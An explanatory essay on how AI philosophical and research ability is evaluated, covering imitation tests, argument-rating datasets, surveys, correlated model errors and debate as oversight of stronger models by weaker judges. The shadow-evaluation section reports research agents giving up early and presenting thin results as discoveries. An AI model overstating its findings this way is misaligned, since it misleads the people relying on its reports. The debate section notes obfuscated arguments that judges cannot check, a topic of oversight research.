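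The researchers had expected experts on Dennett's work to find his answer at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts did so only 51% of the time. The 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, most of whom had graduate degrees in philosophy, did about as well, at 48%. The 98 paid participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were right 24% of the time, which may have been luck.

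Free will was one of the hardest questions. Only 8 of the 25 experts chose Dennett's own answer, that we have free will because we can ask for reasons and consider whether they are persuasive. Eleven chose an answer from the model, which called the question huge and complex and said there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Dennett was a compatibilist, who thought we can be free even if physical forces determine everything we do, and compatibilists often begin by distinguishing types of freedom. The model's answer sounded like the opening of Dennett's argument but, unlike his own answer, gave no reason for his view.

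Some of the experts' successes also relied on superficial cues. They did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers (80%) and Jerry Fodor (76%), partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames.

A plagiarism checker marked none of the model's answers as similar to its training texts, so the model was not reciting them. But some answers were very poor. In one, the claim that nobody can treat a dog badly came right before the claim that one can. Experts gave this answer 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, and paid participants gave it 2.18 for resemblance to any real philosopher.

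Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so a new version of the experiment would probably fool more people. It would still test how closely a model's answers resemble Dennett's, and a model could match his answers on free will perfectly even if he was wrong.

### Advice that people prefer

With later models, researchers began asking people which answers they thought were better. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the "Ethicist" column in The New York Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference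 in nuance. In a separate study, people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

The word "perceived" in the paper's title is important because the raters were members of the public recruited online, and the dilemmas had no answer key. A reader may simply like advice that agrees with her or sounds patient and kind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people should treat such studies with caution because the columnist's questions are so difficult.

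An earlier experiment had the same problem more obviously. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without telling them which was which. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, the participants rated the AI's reasoning higher on almost every dimension. When asked to identify the computer's answers, they did better than chance, possibly because those answers seemed too good. But the human answers came from undergraduates, and there were only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference in ratings to how the answers were worded.

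These results are also less surprising than they look, because developers already train models to write replies that people prefer.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, try to measure AI's philosophical work without requiring agreement on its conclusions. They accept that nobody has the correct answer to questions such as whether humans have free will, but think people can often agree on whether an objection to a given argument is any good. For example, someone who accepts utilitarianism and someone who rejects it can both see that an objection about infinite worlds does not apply to a version of the theory restricted to finite ones.

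Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and philosophy of mind. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts scored each critique on criteria including how central its target was to the text, how strongly it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct, and then gave it an overall score between 0 and 1. Models scored the same critiques, and the researchers compared their scores with the experts'.

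One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if nobody had any moral obligations. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true is agreeing with her about what people ought to do. Three human raters gave the first critique between 0 and 0.05, and the better one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9. It correctly identified the premise as a description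 of a belief, but then treated the content of the belief as if it were part of what the premise asserted.

Most models did better than this overall. For each pair of critiques of the same text, the researchers checked whether a model ranked them in the same order as Cooper, who did most of the rating, and counted a mistake more heavily if she had scored the two far apart. Random scoring had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model tested. The researchers also measured how far scores differed from Cooper's. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, his average error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208, so the model agreed with her a little less than her human colleague did. Developers have released much stronger models since.

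Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, an ability that developers train mainly on questions with easily checked answers. This extra reasoning made little difference to how well models judged philosophy. Turning it on reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were too small to rule out chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that the training does not carry over to conceptual questions.

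This is direct but limited evidence against the hope that skill in mathematics will make models good at philosophy. It comes from 2025 models, and the models with the best general abilities were also the best at judging critiques. Something that makes models better at checkable work also makes them better at judging critiques, even if it is not the extra reasoning.

A model could also score fairly well without following the arguments, by recognising who wrote each critique. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

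The researchers also tested whether people can agree on how strong an argument is when they disagree about its conclusion. Four of them separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of these critiques. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. These results support the method, but the raters were a small group of collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

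One of the three remaining disagreements was about how convincing an intuition was. The method is weakest here, because many arguments about Kant's questions end in conflicting intuitions. If an argument depends on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, a rater can hardly score the critique without taking a side.

Other tests cover argument more broadly. *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tasks, including finding the arguments in a text and writing new ones. It found that judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill for the five families of models it tested. *DebateBench* (2025) uses 32 debates in the format of student competitions, where speakers may have to defend views they think are false. Tests of philosophy itself are scarcer. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, includes Project Gutenberg among its philosophy benchmarks,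 although Project Gutenberg is a library of about 75,000 old books and has no test questions.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, lets researchers separate a model's skill from its opinions. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or you can also take an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

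Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000, so the theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice can cause. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, so this theory recommends taking both, which makes you $1,000 richer whatever the closed box contains.

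*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) contains two kinds of questions. Capability questions have answers that decision theorists would all accept, such as what causal or evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Attitude questions ask for a view on matters where decision theorists disagree, such as which of the two theories is correct.

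The researchers found that models held quite different attitudes, and that a model which favoured one theory on some questions tended to favour it on others. The models that did better on the capability questions also leaned more towards evidential decision theory. This correlation may come from training rather than from the theory's merits, because models pick up both skills and attitudes from their training, and a company that improves the training may change both at once. To rule this out, researchers would need to improve a model's skill without exposing it to any more opinions about the theories, which would be very hard with text that people have written.

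### Referees and journals

Philosophers usually judge one another's work through journals, whose referees often do not know who wrote it. Philosophy & Public Affairs, a leading journal, has published an article that Claude mostly wrote. A Daily Nous post excerpted at bubbles.town reports that Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis and worked with Claude like "a heavy-handed supervisor" with a doctoral student. Goldstein also developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. The article appears under his name and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

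This shows that a capable philosopher can now get publishable work out of a model, but it doesn't show what Claude would have written alone. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), a philosopher quotes Kenny Easwaran, one of the competition's judges, as saying that if a paper looks real throughout and argues for a point, there is almost certainly a human behind it who is thinking, though she was more sceptical herself.

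Acceptance by a journal is only indirect evidence of a paper's quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) calls it "evidence about evidence", because it shows that several demanding experts thought the reasoning deserved attention. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable those experts are.

Expert reviewers in AI research are not very reliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two years in which NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

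Referees can miss serious errors even in physics, which has a strong mathematical tradition. *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports that Physics Letters B published an article based on original work by GPT-5, and that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim later concluded the article was nonsense. Somebody could at least show what was wrong with it. A bad philosophical argument that impressed its referees might remain accepted for longer, because its defenders could call each objection a difference of opinion.

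Philosophers also try out new models informally. Leiter Reports' *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025) describes a "little experiment" on the model by the philosopher Jason Bridges, and answers the question in its title with "A lot, it appears". One advantage of such trials is that an expert chooses a question he knows well. But he also knows that a machine wrote the answer, and one impressive reply is weak evidence of how often the model would produce another.

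The *AI Philosophy Competition* will provide more expert judgements, but entrants may give the AI some guidance and will presumably submit their best essays, so we should learn more from it about the best philosophy people can get from AI than about what a model usually produces. Several judges are known for work on logic and probability, where readers can probably check more of an essay.

### When the original authors do the marking

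The closest thing to a test of AI's judgement on an open question comes from AI research. To avoid relying on unreliable referees, Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each paper's main question to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web for long periods without help. The agent could not look up the papers' findings. The researchers, who had spent months on the questions, then marked the agent's attempts.

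The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality received the highest marks, with 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other.

The agents understood the questions and proposed lines of research close to those the authors had followed. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented this as a discovery. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished early and spent less than half of their budget.

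The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A philosopher who receives a good objection also has to decide whether to qualify the theory or abandon it, and these agents nearly always chose to qualify. The result also suggests a difficulty for the ladder plan, in which each generation of AIs grades the next, because a model may be able to identify the faults in a piece of work without being able to produce a better one.

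Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors who marked them knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But only a strong bias would give good papers scores of 1 and 2, and a second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better.

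Nobody could run quite the same test on free will. The NeurIPS researchers could compare the agent's experimental results with their own and see that its conclusions did not follow from its data. A philosopher who had spent years on free will could judge an agent's essay expertly, but another equally experienced philosopher might judge it quite differently.

### Debates before a weaker judge

The people marking the agents' work could still understand it. For work that markers cannot understand, debate is the main form of scalable oversight that researchers have tested.

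Akbir Khan and colleagues published the best-known results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, could not read the story and relied on the debaters' arguments and quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than without one. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters might have misled them.

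Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with less clear-cut results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. In 2025, Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li reported that debates could help a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one on language tasks with known answers.

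The second situation is much more like philosophy. If two models debated free will, neither would have a text that settles the question, and the judge could read everything they had read. If debate helps mainly by bringing out facts that the judge lacks, it may not help much in philosophy.

The researchers also needed to know the correct answers, because they measured how often the judge was right with and without a debate. In a debate about free will, they could count how many judges changed their minds and measure how confident they became, but a judge who became more confident may have moved towards an error. Cooper and colleagues, who hope their dataset will make AI debates on philosophical questions more useful, point out that only topics with a known truth allow researchers to test whether such arguments help people decide. They add that obfuscated arguments, which are too long or tangled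 for an honest opponent to show the judge where the mistake is, are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere.

Researchers could get somewhat closer by having models debate the parts of philosophy that have agreed answers. One model could defend the argument about Aunt Dahlia and another attack it, or they could argue about what evidential decision theory recommends in an unfamiliar case. If weak judges did well, we would have better reason to trust them to spot a bad inference in an argument about free will, though they would still have to decide whether its premises were true.

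Two models could pass all of these tests by producing plausible, skilful and consistent arguments and still give conflicting answers about free will, as Shulman's competing AIs might about God.

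## Surveys of philosophers, and agreement among AI models

Skilled human philosophers also disagree about free will, and two surveys have counted how many hold each view. In November 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers sent the 30 questions of the PhilPapers Survey to the members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia. About 47% of them, or 931 people, replied. Others could also take part, and PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, counted 3,226 respondents in total, but the figures below come from the 931.

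In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited many more philosophers, 7,685 in all, who worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. To see whether opinion had changed, they compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 of the 2020 respondents, who came from similar departments.

| View | 2009 | 2020, similar departments | 2020, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
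| God: atheism | 72.8% | 74.2% | 66.9% |
| God: theism | 14.6% | 12.5% | 18.9% |
| Free will: compatibilism | 59.1% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Free will: libertarianism | 13.7% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| Free will: there is none | 12.2% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Mind: physicalism | 56.5% | 57.4% | 51.9% |
| Mind: non-physicalism | 27.1% | 25.8% | 32.1% |
| External world: realism | 81.6% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| External world: scepticism | 4.8% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
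| External world: idealism | 4.3% | 4.0% | 6.6% |

These are the people who accepted or leaned towards a view. Most of the others were undecided, rejected the question or preferred an unlisted view. Libertarians, in this sense, think that we are free and that we could not be if earlier events determined everything we do. Physicalists think the mind is entirely physical. Realists about the external world think it exists independently of our minds and that we can know about it, while idealists think reality is fundamentally mental.

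Atheism gained slightly in similar departments, but the overall figure (first and last columns) fell because the second survey reached more believers. The people who answered both times mostly kept their views, though the share of them who denied free will fell from 14.8% to 9.5%.

Asking only the specialists would give a very different result. Among philosophers who chose either theism or atheism in 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the subject than that studying the arguments convinces people that God exists. But we can't tell from the survey how much each explanation contributes, so we can't use it to decide which group to trust.

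A philosopher's answers to different questions are also related. Theists were much more likely than atheists to be libertarians about free will and to reject physicalism. Someone who changed her mind about God might change her mind about free will and physicalism as well.

### Whether philosophers are converging

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) used the 2009 results to argue that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support, and only realism about the external world had more than 80%. Chalmers accepts that philosophers have made progress in other ways, since they understand the issues better than they did and have thought of many new positions.

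A single survey measures current disagreement, so it can't show whether people used to disagree more. Chalmers wanted similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, but without them he compared the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more, while none of Russell's questions has an answer that everyone accepts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already been open for centuries.

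Chalmers's explanation, which is close to Rapaport's point about assumptions, is that a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much. The argument still has an effect, because the philosopher has to work out what else she must now believe. For example, a theist troubled by suffering may give up the claim that God is all-powerful. Chalmers calls the result "sophisticated disagreement".

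He thinks philosophers have done better on smaller questions, especially in showing that some theory is wrong. His main example is the theory that knowledge is simply justified true belief, which Gettier's cases seem to refute. Even this question is less settled than he suggests. When Bourget and Chalmers asked part of their sample about it in 2020, 24% accepted or leaned towards the theory, though some of them may have had an amended version in mind.

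Small results could still add up to answers to the big questions if philosophers built on one another's work as scientists do. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers are highly suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted. An AI could combine thousands of such findings, but a reader who rejected one of them could also reject any conclusion that depended on it.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have solved many of their problems, and that we overlook this because new problems on the same topics have replaced them. For example, Descartes held that matter is just extension in space. He thought we understand extension and thought clearly enough to see that they differ, and concluded that the mind is not material. After his death, scientists and philosophers came to think that matter fills space, but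 left open what matter itself is. Thought may well not be a form of extension, but that no longer shows that it isn't a form of matter.

Stoljar's other main example is Hume's argument that it is never rational to conclude that all emeralds are green because every emerald observed so far has been green. As Stoljar reads him, Hume assumed that evidence can justify a conclusion only by logically guaranteeing it. Hardly any philosopher now accepts this, and most would say that evidence can also justify a conclusion by making it probable enough.

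Both problems consist of three claims that cannot all be true. The first sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable, the second is that something would exceed the limit, and the third is that this thing exists. In both cases, people eventually rejected the first claim. Kant tried something similar in the debate over the age of the world, where he rejected an assumption that both sides shared.

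Stoljar argues that philosophers still debating mind and matter share a topic with Descartes but are asking a different question, since nobody now identifies matter with extension. He compares them to historians who explain one war by an earlier one and then ask what caused the earlier war. In *Philosophy* (2018), an article for Oxford University Press's blog, he adds that people in every field disagree about their current questions, so the disagreement found in the surveys is not special to philosophy.

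Chalmers's comparison with Hilbert partly answers this last point, because the comparison covers questions that were big a century ago. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar that borrows his title, objects that some controversies about the mind have essentially not changed since the seventeenth century.

Stoljar's examples offer more hope for Kant's questions if those questions also contain an assumption that people could drop. Descartes's problem depended on a particular theory of matter. "Does God exist?" doesn't seem to depend on anything so specific, and a medieval theologian and a modern atheist can understand it in roughly the same way. Philosophers have abandoned many arguments about God, including some that once looked decisive, but the question remains open.

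Chalmers suggests that if the big questions are beyond human intelligence, people might build more intelligent beings, which would build still more intelligent ones, until some of them could find the answers. He suspects the questions are hard because human psychology is poorly suited to them, but allows that they may be hard for any mind. If human psychology is the obstacle, AIs that reason differently might agree on questions that divide people.

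### A language model answering for 535 people

Today's models learned from what people wrote, so they may just repeat our opinions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) tested how well they reproduce those opinions, using an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). Most of the statements, such as "Electrons exist," concern scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. Others express the opposing view, instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for making predictions.

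The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answer once as each of the 535 people. For example, they would tell it that it was an experimental physicist who had spent three years on nuclear and particle physics. For philosophers, they supplied the person's position in the debate, which made the task easier. OpenAI released the model before the survey came out, so it could not have memorised the results.

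The model's mean rating of a statement differed from the physicists' by 8.4 points on average, and from the philosophers' by 8.9. The gap was below 10 points on about two thirds of the statements, but it reached 24.6 points for physicists' ratings of the claim that general relativity is a useful tool and does not reveal an underlying order in nature. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano came about equally close to the physicists' averages. The model's simulated physicists were more realist than its simulated philosophers, as in the human survey, but both simulated groups were less realist than their human counterparts.

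The model reproduced the averages much better than the disagreements. On many statements, the human ratings were spread across the whole scale or concentrated at one end, while the model's ratings clustered around a middle value. Using these artificial respondents to find out how divided physicists are would therefore give the wrong answer. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that individual people and their artificial counterparts can have limited resemblance.

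The model's answers were more consistent than the humans', and the researchers remark that one might "provocatively" call machines better philosophers for this reason. Their measure counts agreement with instrumentalism as disagreement with realism, then gives a high score to anyone whose ratings vary little. A person who rated every statement 50 would be perfectly coherent by this measure, so the model may have scored well partly by avoiding extremes.

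Pizzochero and Dellaferrera caution that language models are mostly backward-looking, because their outputs reflect the distribution of views in the text they learned from. This is fine for finding out what physicists think. But on the question of whether electrons exist, 535 answers from one model are hardly more informative than a single answer, which is itself largely a report of human opinion.

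### When a majority is worth following

Suppose models from several companies all said that we have free will in the compatibilist sense. Most philosophers in the surveys say the same, so the models may have learned the view from them. But if the models had judged the question separately, their agreement might be strong evidence for the view. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when agreement of this kind is strong evidence.

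Imagine five judges answering a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and whether one makes a mistake has no bearing on whether another does. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

These add up to about 0.84, so the group is right about 84% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 32%, so the group is right less often than any one judge. Adding judges widens the gap. With 101 judges, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right only about 2% of the time in the second.

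When all five of the better judges give the same answer, it is right about 99% of the time, compared with about 12% when all five of the worse judges agree. Agreement alone does not show which kind of judges we have, and we cannot find out without an answer key. If the judges have picked up Kant's natural illusion from human writing, they could easily do worse than chance on questions about the world as a whole.

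The calculation also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. It is easiest to see what happens otherwise when judges give numbers and we average them. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of *n* judgements has only 1/*n* of the variance (the usual measure of random error) of a single one. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, they cancel less, and the *n* judgements are worth only

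n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At *r* = 0 this is *n*, and at *r* = 1 it is 1. Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent models. A thousand of them would still be worth less than 1.25, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

Philosophers' judgements are not independent either, since they read the same books and learn from one another. If the 1,785 people in the 2020 survey had given probabilities, and the correlation between their errors had been only 0.1, their average would have been about as accurate as the average of ten independent judgements. Nobody knows the real correlation. Their persistent disagreement at least shows that they do not all copy the same source.

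### How similar the models' mistakes are

Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistake on questions with known answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the pattern on a much larger scale. It compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because two good models will often agree by both being right.

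In one set of results from 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. In another set, from 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or were built on the same design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs were different.

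Some of these shared mistakes may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share a mistake, and this will happen more often with good models. A question with a tempting wrong answer can also lead people who have never met to make the same mistake. Neither explanation makes the agreement better evidence, because counting the models' answers as separate votes would still count the same error twice.

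The formula above requires a correlation, so the 60% figure cannot be used in it. Kim and colleagues calculated correlations in a separate test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted particular jobs. They measured how each model's ratings differed from a human's, and found that these differences correlated at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. At that level, ten models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models err together, because any error in the human's rating would make all the models seem wrong in the same way.

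The results also matter for plans in which AIs grade other AIs. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given, and underrated more accurate ones, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong itself. In the ladder plan, such a grader would underrate the better philosophers it was supposed to find.

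Kim and colleagues report similar results from other researchers. Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's, and Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a person without the answer key would not have known which model to believe.

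### What independent agreement would take

Choosing models from different companies is a start, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough. The companies collect much of the same text, and some of that text now comes from other companies' models. Developers could instead train models on separate collections. One might contain mathematics and science but no philosophy, another might draw mainly on Indian and Chinese traditions, and a third might leave out everything written about free will. Each model would have less to learn from, so it might be less capable, and all of them would still be learning from humans.

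The later stages of training would also have to differ. If every company rewards its models for giving balanced answers on religion, the models will agree that the question of God is difficult, and their agreement will reflect the companies' training choices.

Agreement among models would be more interesting if it went against the text they were trained on. Fewer than 7% of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted idealism. If several models with different training all gave idealism as their answer, copying the majority would probably not explain it. The models might still share a flaw, such as a bias toward theories that posit few kinds of things, but it would be worth finding out what led to that answer.

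To do that, people would need to inspect the models' reasons. If ten models reach compatibilism through the same argument, we have one argument, which we can judge without counting the models. If they reach it through different arguments, an opponent must deny more premises, although Chalmers warns that someone who can easily reject each argument can often easily reject them all. A model's written reasons may also differ from the process that produced its answer, so researchers would need to look inside the model or test whether its answer changes when they remove one of the stated reasons.

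Even models that passed these tests might agree on a question that has no correct answer. People from different cultures like sweet food, and the best explanation is that they have similar bodies. Agreement among AIs about what counts as a free action could likewise come from something they have in common. An argument showing why the answer must be true would rule this out, but then our reason to accept the answer would be the argument, which a single model could have supplied.

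## Arguments about accepting a machine's philosophical judgement

An AI's answer is harder to deal with if it comes without an argument we can follow. Suppose a future AI is reliable on philosophical questions and its answer is that we have no free will, but its reasons are too long or strange for anyone to follow. We may never be able to establish that an AI is this reliable, but if we grant that it is, we can ask what we would gain by believing it.

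Philosophical deference means believing a philosophical claim because another person or a machine asserts it, without grasping the reasons. Kant's 1784 essay condemned this habit in general terms. Recent philosophers have looked more closely at what, if anything, is wrong with it, but they have mostly discussed moral claims, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to questions such as free will.

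### True belief without understanding

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, distinguishes knowing that a moral claim is true from understanding why it is true. On her account, understanding is a set of abilities. People who understand why a claim is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can infer the claim from the reason for it and supply the reason when given the claim. They can also do this for similar claims, so they can handle new cases.

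The AI's answer would give us none of these abilities. Someone who understood why ordinary people are not free could say whether we are any freer than a sleepwalker who breaks a vase, a man who steals to pay for heroin, or a woman whose character changed because of a brain tumour. We would have to go back to the AI about each of them, and would end up with four answers and no idea what connects them.

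If an AI told us that "the will is not free" but not why, we might not know what we had learned. Its reason might be that nobody could ever have acted differently. Many compatibilists would reply that they already suspected this, and that this kind of freedom is not the kind that matters for praise and blame. But the AI might instead mean that our decisions never respond to reasons at all, in which case blame makes little sense on almost any view.

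An AI's answer that there is no free will would still be useful. Some people think it is fair to make criminals suffer because they deserve it, but only if they acted freely. They would have to give up either that kind of punishment or their trust in the AI. Philosophers would also learn that every argument for free will contains a mistake, which would make the mistakes easier to look for.

### What is odd about moral deference

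*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses two examples to introduce a puzzle from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John asks a moral expert whether he may eat meat, and when she says he may, he believes her without asking why. Luc has done nothing strange, but most people feel that John has, even if he already knows every relevant fact about farming and animals and takes only the moral judgement on trust.

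McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents this as a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts and some people know them, those people should be able to pass them on as easily as they could tell someone where Tartu is. The same puzzle arises for anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether we are free.

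Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, argues that our inability to tell who the moral experts are does not fully explain what seems wrong with moral deference. He imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions, and thinks something is wrong with using it even if its answers are true. He also imagines losing his moral beliefs through amnesia and then discovering that he used to think abortion was wrong. It would be odd to adopt the belief on that evidence, although he has no reason to suspect his earlier self of lying. Similarly, a philosopher who had lost her memory might find her own book and see from the cover that she once denied free will. She would still want to read it, even if she trusted its author completely.

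Hills thinks that actions based on deference lack moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Howell's objection concerns character. Virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and a belief she takes on trust may have no connection with the rest. If we took an AI's word that nobody is free, for example, we would say so but go on resenting the driver who cut in front of us and feeling guilty about our own lies. Hills replies that beliefs from intuition can be just as isolated, and that a true belief taken on trust may be the first step towards a better-connected set.

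### Defenders of deference

Other philosophers see little or nothing wrong with moral deference. Hills reports three explanations from Paulina Sliwa for why it seems odd. Some of the usual examples involve people ignorant of something basic, such as whether killing the innocent is wrong, and we are troubled by their ignorance rather than their deference. Others involve disputed questions, and trusting one person on a disputed question would be a mistake in any subject. Finally, someone who asks for a moral verdict may just want to avoid responsibility. Sliwa holds that without these complications there is nothing wrong with trusting a moral adviser.

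Sliwa's second explanation applies strongly to free will today, because experts disagree about it, but not to our example, where we have assumed that the AI adviser is reliable. If Sliwa is right, any remaining discomfort about believing the AI may be a habit formed without such an adviser.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that, other things being equal, we are morally obliged to reduce our risk of doing wrong, so we are sometimes obliged to defer to someone more likely to be right. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it except in glaring cases. When women he has reason to trust tell him that a man is sexist, Jones thinks he should believe them even if he cannot see why.

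A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that understanding is better than knowledge alone but denies that this is a reason to ignore reliable testimony. This seems right in our example too. If we refused to believe the AI, we would lose the true belief and still lack the reasons for it.

### From ethics to metaphysics

Keith Allen's *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?* (2019) extends the debate to philosophy in general. Allen finds it reasonable to believe in black holes because a physicist tells us they exist, but problematic to believe that free will is compatible with determinism because the philosopher David Lewis tells us so. He sees no such problem in trusting a report of what Lewis argued. Allen also quotes John Locke, who compared borrowed opinions to fairy money, which turns from gold to leaves when you try to spend it.

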